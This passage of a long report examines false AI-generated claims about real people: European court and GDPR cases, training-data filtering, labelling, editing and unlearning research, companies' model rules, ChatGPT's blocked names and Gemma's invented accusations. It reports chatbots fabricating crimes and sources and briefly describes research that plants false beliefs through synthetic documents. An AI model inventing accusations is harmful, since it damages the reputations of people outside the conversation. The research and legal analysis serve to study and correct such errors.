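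Two of the publishers' claims failed. The first was about a statement that they worked with a certain debt collector. The publishers had not disproved the statement, and the judges did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second was about a statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Neither overview contained that statement, and a court can't forbid an opinion that readers may form for themselves.

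Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. Google said it had already changed the overviews, but the judges held that the algorithms might produce the same claims again and that the company had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty. That reasoning suits language models better than a rule that ends the case after one corrected answer, because a model's answers vary.

The judgment is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Deutsche Welle, 2026). The company called the errors "specific and narrow" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*.

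### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, the regional court Berlin II ruled for Google, rejecting trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In the judges' view, users understand that such summaries come from other people's websites, and Google only provides the technical framework. Grünecker considers this view closer to how AI search works than the Munich court's.

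The Berlin view is reasonable for a summary that sticks to its sources. It is much less convincing when the accusation does not appear on any linked page. The Berlin case also did not concern anyone's reputation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false. The Federal Court of Justice may get a chance to address the disagreement, since Vetrugno reports that a higher court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in another unfair competition case.

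In August 2025, the chatbot Grok publicly replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list falsely included the campaign group Campact, with a high share of its funding attributed to the federal government. The Hamburg regional court ordered xAI, Grok's developer, not to repeat the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges didn't think that users would discount a post because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so users would probably trust them more.

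xAI had adopted the answers as its own by presenting them on Grok's account. The order was preliminary, and the main proceedings were still open when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported on it. heise online also asked Grok the question, and Grok correctly answered that taxes did not fund Campact.

Those claimants were organisations, but a case in Aachen concerned a doctor. On 28 August 2026, a colleague told him about a search for his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than AI Overviews, falsely attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. The doctor had recently left a post as professor and senior consultant at a university hospital, which may have made the two men easier to confuse.

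The doctor asked Google to delete the answer the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed to get it removed. The Aachen regional court then granted an injunction, and *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported it on 8 October. The doctor had an order less than six weeks after learning of the error, whereas Jeffery Battle's similar complaint about Bing took more than a year to reach a ruling on where he could bring it. But an injunction doesn't award compensation or require Google to explain how its system confused the two men.

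### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals another legal option. The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because it protects only people. It covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable person and can include false information.

Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
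- Article 16 lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data and the completion of incomplete data.
- Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain situations, for example when a company has processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

A company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority free of charge. The authority can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also ask a court for compensation.

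Epistemic markers also matter under these rules. If Ellison is innocent, "Prosecutors charged Ellison with bribery" can still be an accurate record of what prosecutors did, but "Ellison took bribes" would be inaccurate from the start. If a court later acquits her, she could argue that the record of the charge is incomplete without the acquittal.

People may still have to provide evidence that a claim about them is false. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that somebody who asks a search engine to remove links to false information must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but does not need to win a court case first. A clean criminal record certificate might be enough to disprove an invented conviction, but a vague rumour about someone's private life is much harder to disprove.

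### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he was serving 21 years in prison for killing two of his sons, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.)

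noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle and that a small notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes did not excuse this. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to order the company to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it would stop producing false results about Holmen. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave the false answer. noyb's concern was that the false information might still be in the model.

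No decision appears to be public, more than a year and a half after noyb filed the complaint. noyb's earlier complaint about ChatGPT, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

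### Whether a model contains personal data

If the false answer has stopped, Holmen's remaining demand depends on whether the GDPR applies to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that it does not. A language model stores numbers that describe relationships between tokens, and in the authority's view neither the tokens nor the numbers relate to an identifiable person. The authority acknowledged that models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text, but did not accept this as proof that they store personal data in the legal sense.

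The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract the personal data used in training directly from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

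| Issue | Hamburg's discussion paper | The Board's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer about a person | The GDPR applies to the output | The GDPR applies to the output |
| Correction or erasure inside the model | Not available, because the model holds no personal data | Possible if the model is not anonymous |
| A model trained unlawfully | Using it can still be lawful | Using it may be unlawful, and an authority could order erasure of the dataset or even the model |

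The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better. Researchers can prompt a model with a name and get back facts from its training text, and it is hard to see why storing those facts as numbers should take them outside the law. A compressed file also consists of numbers nobody can read directly. Hamburg's position has the practical advantage of directing complaints to the output, where a company can act quickly.

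Even the Board's approach is hard to apply to Holmen's case, because its tests concern personal data used in training. If ChatGPT learned his home town from a web page but made up the killings as it wrote, the model may contain no accusation to erase. Someone falsely accused because of a rumour in the training text would have a stronger argument that the model contains the accusation. An authority would therefore need to know where the claim came from to choose the right remedy, and it can demand information from OpenAI that Holmen can't get himself. Whether engineers can remove one claim without damaging the rest of the model is a separate question.

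### Changes under way in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. AI developers could use this to argue that their models fall outside the GDPR, but the argument would be poor where the model produces the person's full name, as ChatGPT did with Holmen's. The package would also make it easier for developers to justify training on personal data. The Board objected to the new definition in February 2026. The amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

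New EU product liability rules, which cover software, will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let people claim compensation for a defective product without proving fault, but only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, not for damage to a reputation. Somebody in Holmen's position could perhaps claim if a false answer caused a medically recognised psychological injury. A lost job or a cancelled contract would not be enough, so most people would still have to rely on national defamation law or the GDPR.

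## Filtering the training data, correcting it and removing what was learned

A court or regulator can order a company to stop its model from giving a false answer, but engineers still have to find a way to do it. Before training, they can leave pages out of the data, label them or rewrite them. After training, they can train the model further on corrections or try to remove what it has learned.

### What developers filter out

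The team behind Apertus, the open Swiss model, documents its filters in unusual detail. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, describes how the team checked the robots.txt files, in which website owners state what automated crawlers may copy, of the million English and million non-English sites that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed its pages from the whole corpus, including copies dating back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text.

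Only a site's owner can opt out, so Mara Ellison, the invented councillor, can't remove a forum thread that accuses her of taking bribes. If newspapers opt out more often than forums do, the corpus could lose the article that clears her and keep the thread. Late opt-outs also have a limited effect. Xu and colleagues applied the rule to the new data for Apertus 1.5, but they built that version by continuing to train the first one. The first version may already have learned from pages whose owners objected later.

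The filter for personal data searches for patterns and replaces e-mail addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and international bank account numbers with placeholders. Names have no fixed pattern and the filter doesn't look for them, so "Mara Ellison took bribes" passes through unchanged. Deleting every name would protect her, but it would also keep the model from learning anything about public figures.

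The team also trained classifiers to score text in nine languages for toxicity, meaning prejudice, violence and abuse, and removed the worst 5% in each. A calmly worded accusation would probably pass this filter. Quality filters that favour educational and well-structured text should exclude much gossip, but not a well-written but false article. The first version of the multilingual quality filter covered only the 20 languages with the most text, and Xu and colleagues extended it to 100.

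Apertus also trains with a modified loss called Goldfish loss, which ignores a random 2% or so of the tokens so that the model doesn't memorise passages word for word. This should do little to stop the model learning a rumour that appears in many wordings, because it can learn the claim without memorising any one page.

### Filtering a topic and filtering rumours

The strongest evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. To find these documents, they used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant papers. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier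 in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions, excluding any that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, which hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. They were also substantially resistant to finetuning on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

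O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing insults. A particular rumour about Ellison would be precise knowledge of this kind. Inventing crimes for people the model has little information about is a general tendency, so removing rumours might not stop it.

Finding the rumours is the harder problem. A filter can recognise a virology paper by a word like "sarbecovirus", but a rumour about bribery uses the same words as a court report. Whether "Ellison took bribes" is a rumour depends on facts that the document may not contain, and a later verdict can change the answer.

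Even a fairly accurate filter would discard a lot of true reporting. In a made-up example, a corpus has 100,000 pages that connect a named person with wrongdoing, of which 10,000 spread unfounded rumours and 90,000 report the matter accurately. A filter catches 90% of the rumours but also flags some accurate pages by mistake.

| Accurate pages flagged by mistake | Rumours removed | Accurate pages removed | Share of removed pages that were accurate |
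|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 9,000 | 18,000 | 67% |

With a 10% error rate, the filter removes one accurate page for every rumour, and 1,000 rumours still get through. The mistakes would probably not be random either. Careful articles often use words like "alleged" and "denied", so a classifier could easily mistake these articles for gossip and keep a false story that states the accusation as fact.

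In a test that included ordinary web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is reasonable when what's lost is some harmless biology text. A rumour filter that did the same would also remove reports that correct the rumours.

Filtering also has no effect on what a model reads after training. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A chatbot that had never trained on the thread about Ellison could still find it in a web search.

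### Labelling the source

A developer can keep a doubtful page and label it with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the name of each page's website before its text. Their example is Apple's Tim Cook, who is the subject of both biographies and jokes on the web that he doesn't cook any more. They included these labels for the first 90% of training but computed the loss only on the page itself. They left the labels out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

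A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion labelled tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Labels also raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is the result most relevant to rumours, but it comes from a single training run, and choosing better pages without labels gave a score of 37.8%.

The model had learned something about individual sites, since it answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt named a trivia site and 53.6% when it named 4chan, an anonymous forum. But Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that labels mainly help by grouping pages from the same source. A model can learn from such grouping what 4chan posts are like without learning that they are unreliable.

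Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that training sped up when documents were labelled with full web addresses or with finely graded quality scores, but not when the same scores were rounded to three levels. A label with only two values, "rumour" and "report", would be coarser still. However, their scores measured educational value and their tests measured general knowledge, so a coarse label might still help with rumours.

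The benefit of labels may also depend on how a user asks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this by training models on artificial languages with and without labels, and Fan and colleagues note that the benefit varies with the length of the prompt. Questions about a person can be very short, such as "Who is Mara Ellison?"

Results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that a label can change when a model mentions a claim without changing whether the model believes it. They put a special prefix before each false document and, like Gao and colleagues, left the prefix out of the loss. The model then brought up the planted claim less often in unrelated conversations but believed it about as deeply. The prefix had no meaning, so a label that had proved informative about other pages might have more effect.

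Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested informative tags, which had a small effect on what their model learned. They also tested tags that were sometimes wrong and found that, when the tags were right most of the time, the model learned false definitions with the trusted tag better than true definitions with the distrusted tag. If real labels work like this, a false accusation that somebody mislabels as reliable could do more damage than one with no label.

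Training on accurate labels can also teach a model to rely on the label instead of the content. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, finetuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the words "Reward: 5" always marked the right option. When they moved the words to a wrong option, the models chose it 97 to 100% of the time. Without the words, the models still answered most questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A model trained on pages marked "verified" might treat any web page containing that word as reliable.

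Someone also has to label the errors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers that their publishers had officially corrected or retracted. The training datasets lacked the correction and retraction notices, although public registers list many of them in machine-readable form. Larger models chose the corrected version when the prompt included a label, but the study did not measure the effect of labels in training. There is seldom such a register for accusations against private people.

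Researchers have tested source labels in real pretraining, mainly to see whether they improve efficiency and general knowledge. Ahdritz and Kleiman expect that more capable models trained this way will judge sources better, but they note that the existing ones are small and lack modern finetuning.

### Rewriting the sentence

A label is separate from the claim it qualifies, as were the disclaimers that failed to stop Slocum and colleagues' model from learning plausible falsehoods. Rewriting the claim puts the qualification in the same sentence. For example, "Mara Ellison took bribes" could become "An anonymous forum user accused Mara Ellison of taking bribes but gave no evidence." A passage cut from the middle of the page would then still show who made the claim.

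The closest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, in which changing "arrests for arson" to the accurate wording about charges stopped the model from asserting arson arrests. That change replaced one legal relationship with another. The rewritten sentence about Ellison still puts her name beside "bribes", so the model might still learn to associate her with bribery even if it no longer learns the accusation. "An inquiry found that Ellison had handled the contracts properly" avoids the word, but a rewriter could write this only with information about the inquiry.

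Developers already use language models to rewrite web pages for training, though for other purposes. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses Llama 3.3 70B to identify a page's purpose and then write a better version. A classifier keeps the results that most resemble good explanations. Such a process could rewrite a rambling rumour as a clear one.

*DataOrchestra* (2026) uses a more cautious method. Its instructions require the rewriting model to preserve meaning, add no knowledge while cleaning up the text, and never contradict the text when adding explanations. These rules would preserve an "allegedly" already in the text, but would also stop the model from correcting a false accusation. The method also splits long pages into pieces that can begin mid-sentence, which can separate a claim from its "prosecutors allege". The same can happen in the short passages that search systems use.

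Developers can also rewrite the example answers used in finetuning. The method in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) removes claims that the original model does not reproduce when tested, so that finetuning doesn't train it to state things it hasn't learned. Each test prompts the model twice with each of five questions and compares the ten replies with the claim. In one case, an example answer correctly attributed some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the model named a U2 song all ten times, so the method replaced the answer with a refusal.

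That might reduce pure invention about obscure people, while also removing true statements. It would not remove a familiar rumour, because it tests whether the model recalls a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the model had learned from gossip that Ellison took bribes, the accusation would pass the test.

### Training on the truth afterwards

The obvious way to correct a falsehood that a model has learned is to train it on the correct statement. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with the capital cities in their card game. They first trained some models further on text that left out the countries concerned, which did not remove the falsehoods. In one study, answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after this training.

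The researchers then trained models on true statements about the same capitals. The result depended on how the false statements had entered the original training text.

| How the falsehood had entered | Direct questions favouring the true capital after correction | Correct choices in the game after correction |
|---|---|---|
| In place of true statements | 96.4–100% | 10.8% |
| Alongside true statements | 98.8% | 82.7% |

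In the first setting, the corrected models answered direct questions well but played the game no better than chance, which is 12.5% with eight cards. Models that had never learned the falsehoods chose correctly 88.4% of the time after the same correction, so the extra training alone does not explain the failure.

The models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not kept it in some hidden form. But their answers to the game's yes-or-no questions had become almost useless. They answered "true" 50.1% of the time when that was correct and 49.0% of the time when it was not. Their answers got worse even on questions that didn't depend on which of the two capitals was right.

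The second setting is more encouraging, as correct choices fell only from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it. Most well-known people are probably closer to this case, since the web usually has true reports about them alongside the rumours. Someone known only from a false story is closer to the first setting. The evidence is limited to one model and three runs, because corrected Llama and Gemma models lost much of their ability to play even when they had never learned the falsehoods.

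These corrections also supplied a simple fact to replace the false answer, as "The capital of France is Paris" does. "Ellison did not take bribes" only denies the claim, which is harder for a model to learn from. A developer who corrects an accusation should therefore test the model with more than the direct question.

### Editing one fact

Model editing changes a chosen fact by altering a model's internal numbers directly. Meng and colleagues, who traced facts to the middle layers of GPT models, also proposed a method for this, called ROME. It treats an MLP layer as a lookup table. The internal state at the end of a person's name is the key, *k*, and the layer's output is the value, which carries what the model associates with that person. To change a fact, the method calculates a new value *v\** for the person's key *k\** and adjusts the layer's matrix *W*:

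`W_new = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)`

After the change, *k\** produces exactly *v\**. The matrix *C* describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb them as little as possible. The output for any other key *k* changes by a fraction *s* of the change made for *k\**:

`s = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)`

For an unrelated name, *s* should be near 0. The two invented women called Mirela Tossard, a dentist and an accountant with a fraud conviction, have identical keys if the text before the name doesn't distinguish them, so *s* is 1. An edit that removed the false conviction from the dentist would also remove the true one from the accountant. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

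Writing "the dentist Mirela Tossard" would make the keys differ, but extra words cause other problems. Slocum and colleagues compared their synthetic documents with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method. To use AlphaEdit, they had to break each false story into single sentences with very short subjects and objects. The model could not connect these sentences into one story if they had too little context, but too much context tied the edit to the surrounding words instead of the subject. Writing more versions of each sentence did not reliably help, and synthetic documents worked much better.

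They were planting falsehoods, which is not quite the same task as removing one, but an accusation is still a story of this kind, with a person, an act, an accuser and an outcome. An editor also needs something to put in place of the accusation. An edit can replace Paris with Rome as the capital of France, but there is no obvious replacement for a crime that never happened.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. The most reliable way is to train it again without them. O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models each took about five days on 128 powerful processors, so a company can't do this for every complaint about a much larger one. Engineers therefore use approximations. A common one continues training with a loss such as

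`L = −L_forget + λ · L_retain`

Here *L_forget* is the ordinary loss on the texts to remove. The minus sign means training makes those texts less likely. *L_retain* is the loss on texts the model should still predict well, and *λ* sets its weight. If *λ* is too small, the model can forget much more than intended. Another approach trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the removed material.

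TOFU, a benchmark published by Maini, Feng and colleagues in 2024, tests unlearning methods on 200 invented authors. A model first learns 20 questions and answers about each author, and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model without any data on the ones to be forgotten. They measure how probable each model makes right answers relative to wrong ones, and use a statistical test to check whether the two models can be told apart. The benchmark also tests how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world. None of the methods first tested on TOFU unlearned effectively.

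RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), is closer to the problem of rumours because it uses 200 real, famous people. The unlearning method receives only the person's name and the model, without the texts to forget. This is realistic because developers often can't find every page from which a model learned about someone. The benchmark tests whether the knowledge can be recovered with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and prompts designed to get around the unlearning, which often brought back knowledge that seemed to be gone. Methods that removed more knowledge also tended to damage knowledge about related people and subjects.

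Both benchmarks test whether a model can forget everything about a person, but Ellison would want it to forget one accusation and retain what it knows about her career. Neither was designed to test cases where people share a name. If a method identifies people only by name, carrying out the dentist's request could easily erase what the model knows about the accountant. A proper test would include pairs of namesakes and check whether the model has forgotten the false claim about one and retained the true facts about the other.

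Further training can also bring knowledge back. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. The models recovered most of their accuracy on others that were not in the retraining text. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the information.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even unrelated training could undo such a change. They tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text but leaves other processing alone. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but quickly stopped working when they finetuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed biology. Models trained on filtered data still lacked the biology knowledge after this finetuning. Users of a commercial chatbot can't retrain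 it, but its developer does so regularly, and a routine update might unintentionally bring back an accusation.

Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped the model from using a biology passage placed in the prompt, which filtering could not do, though further finetuning defeated this protection too. If a similar block kept a model from processing text about Ellison and bribery, the model couldn't repeat the accusation from a web page, but it also couldn't report that the inquiry cleared her.

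## Refusals, blocked names and rules for talking about people

Removing an accusation from a model is so hard that companies mostly try to control what reaches the user. They can train the model to decline or qualify certain answers, run a separate program that blocks an answer before anyone reads it, or withdraw the product. These measures can look much the same to a user, but they apply in different places and fail in different ways.

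| Control | What it changes | Where it applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model's internal numbers | Wherever the model runs, unless somebody finetunes it again | The model misjudges a question, or drops its caveats because a user asks it to |
| Name filter | The text that a product displays | Only in that product | It stops harmless answers about namesakes and misses accusations that don't use the name |
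| Withdrawal | How easily people can reach the model | Only in the withdrawn product | Copies elsewhere still produce the same answers |

### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority that determines what can override it. Nothing in a conversation can override a "root" rule. An explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a "user" rule, and even hints in the conversation can override a "guideline".

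Privacy is a root rule. Models must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is on the web. They may share information about public figures that is generally public and "unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The examples are mostly about contact details. A model should give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not her personal mobile number, and OpenAI marks withholding both as a violation.

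Read literally, the condition about harm would rule out much reporting on powerful people, since an accurate account of a minister's fraud conviction harms the minister. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because another of its rules is that models should never avoid a topic "solely because it is sensitive or controversial". But that rule is only a guideline, so if a model treated the two as conflicting, it would have to follow the privacy rule.

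On accuracy, OpenAI names "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a harmful mistake, next to wrong doses of medicine. A model that isn't confident should look the matter up, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
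5. a confident wrong answer

If Mara Ellison, the invented councillor, took no bribes, "I don't know" is therefore better than "she may have taken bribes". The ranking doesn't show how much better. Suppose a false accusation does *c* times as much harm as a correct answer does good. By the same arithmetic as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the model should make the accusation only if its probability of being right is above

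`c / (1 + c)`

If *c* is 99, the model needs to be more than 99% sure. OpenAI's advice on when to express uncertainty mentions the consequences "to the user", but a false accusation mostly harms someone who isn't in the conversation.

The advice on uncertainty is also only a guideline, so a request for a short answer without caveats can override it. A stronger rule against factual errors should still keep the model from stating a falsehood, but Chen and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.1 showed that it often doesn't. OpenAI updated the rules on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The word "unsupported" matters for people like Ellison because a model seldom has proof that a private person was never convicted.

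The 2025 text contains one example that is close to a rumour, though it concerns a company. A user asks why Acme wants to buy another firm. The approved answer attributes the possible motives to reports and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states a motive as fact and one that dismisses the question as speculation.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It asks Claude to be honest and to express no more confidence than it has, and it treats privacy as one of several values to weigh, along with access to information. It covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models" and does not fully fit some specialised ones. Google wrote in its 2024 policy guidelines for the Gemini app that the app should avoid false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. That list left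 out reputation, although a person can easily lose a job over a false criminal record.

### How often models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap with 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. Refusing a request that the rules allow, or answering one that they forbid, counts as a failure.

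GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have helped it slightly. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters. They give no separate figure for questions about people, and one would mean little because there are fewer than three conversations per clause on average.

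The Apertus team tested questions about private individuals but reported no counts. So there is still no good public measurement of how often the main commercial chatbots wrongly refuse to discuss a named person.

A useful test would need to measure at least two things in the same model: how often it accuses innocent people, and how often it refuses to report misconduct that a court has established. A model that refuses every question about people would make no false accusations, but only because it reports nothing at all. The test should also include people with common names, because a model could do well on both measures and still confuse two people called David Mayer.

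### ChatGPT and David Mayer

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it began to write, then deleted its text and displayed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza as other names that caused the same problem. OpenAI had lifted the block on David Mayer just before the article appeared.

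OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the problem. Both statements could be true if a privacy tool flagged the wrong name. But OpenAI did not explain whom the tool was supposed to protect, and TechCrunch, as quoted by Mind Matters, reported that the company would give no further detail about its tools or process.

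Some users suspected that the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had made no request. Others thought it referred to a historian who had died in 2023. Official agencies had once mistaken him for a Chechen terrorist who used the same name as an alias. There is no evidence that the block concerned the historian either.

The blocks on the other names are easier to explain, though only in part. Ars Technica thinks complaints about false answers probably led to them. In mid-2023, it first came across the block on Hood, the whistleblower whom ChatGPT falsely described as an offender. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT falsely accused him of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Scorza is an Italian lawyer who tests data protection rules by using himself as an example.

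That explanation doesn't fit Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet governance. He had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Turley's name was also blocked, though he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*). A lawsuit was not enough to get a name blocked, since ChatGPT could still discuss Mark Walters while he was suing OpenAI. *The New York Times* had cited work by both professors in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit and got no errors.

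OpenAI does not appear to have published its list of blocked names or its criteria for adding a name. There also seems to be no public record of which names, if any, ChatGPT still blocks in 2026.

### Why a name filter leaves the model unchanged

OpenAI has not described the tool in detail, but the tests by users and journalists suggest that it worked roughly like this:

1. A user asks about David Mayer, and the model begins an answer in the same way as for any other question.
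2. ChatGPT displays the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it.
3. A separate program compares the growing text with a list of names.
4. When it finds a match, it stops the answer, deletes the text on the screen and displays an error message.

One test makes step 3 fairly clear. 404 Media reported that the error also appeared when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The name was not in that prompt, so the program must have found it in the model's output.

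None of these steps changes the model's internal numbers, so any strong association between a name and a crime would remain after the error message. Ars Technica found that the name blocks had no effect in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. A recruitment firm using such a product could therefore receive a false accusation that the block would hide from ChatGPT users.

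The filter also can't catch an accusation that avoids the exact name. If "Mara Ellison" were on the list, an answer about "the councillor who opened the new library" would get through, and one about "Cllr M. Ellison" might too. A company could add more spellings, but each addition would affect more namesakes.

Blocking a name is still a reasonable emergency measure. A company can do it within minutes, whereas retraining takes far longer and may not work. In the case of Martin Bernklau, where the false answers about him changed from day to day, a complete block would at least have stopped new accusations in that product. A permanent block is harder to defend, especially if the person never asked for it.

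A more selective filter could block only answers that contain both the name and a word such as "bribes". A teacher could then use a class list that includes a Mara Ellison. But the filter would still block "the inquiry found that Ellison took no bribes", unless it could distinguish a denial from an accusation.

### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. In autumn 2025, people could also try it on AI Studio, Google's website for developers. At a Senate hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative about news articles that Gemma had invented. The articles falsely linked her and the activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations.

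Blackburn then found that when asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma falsely answered that she had and linked to news articles that did not exist. She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the company removed Gemma from AI Studio. Google said it had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers, and developers could still use it through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

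The question did not presuppose that anyone had accused her. A model with nothing to support the accusation should have said it knew of none. Her fame may have made a refusal less likely, if this version of Gemma had a familiarity signal like the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Nobody has published a trace of this answer, so that is only a guess.

According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Google replied that such hallucinations are unavoidable in language models and that removing the model was sufficient. Blackburn objected that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of other products. She is right that the withdrawal did nothing about those copies, which Google has no practical way to recall from other people's computers.

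She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when given the same question, and concluded that Google's choices caused the harm. One question is a small test, and Gemini differs from Gemma in size and training as well as in its safeguards. Still, her comparison counts against the claim that Gemma's answer was unavoidable. So does Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't rule out a model that declines to guess.

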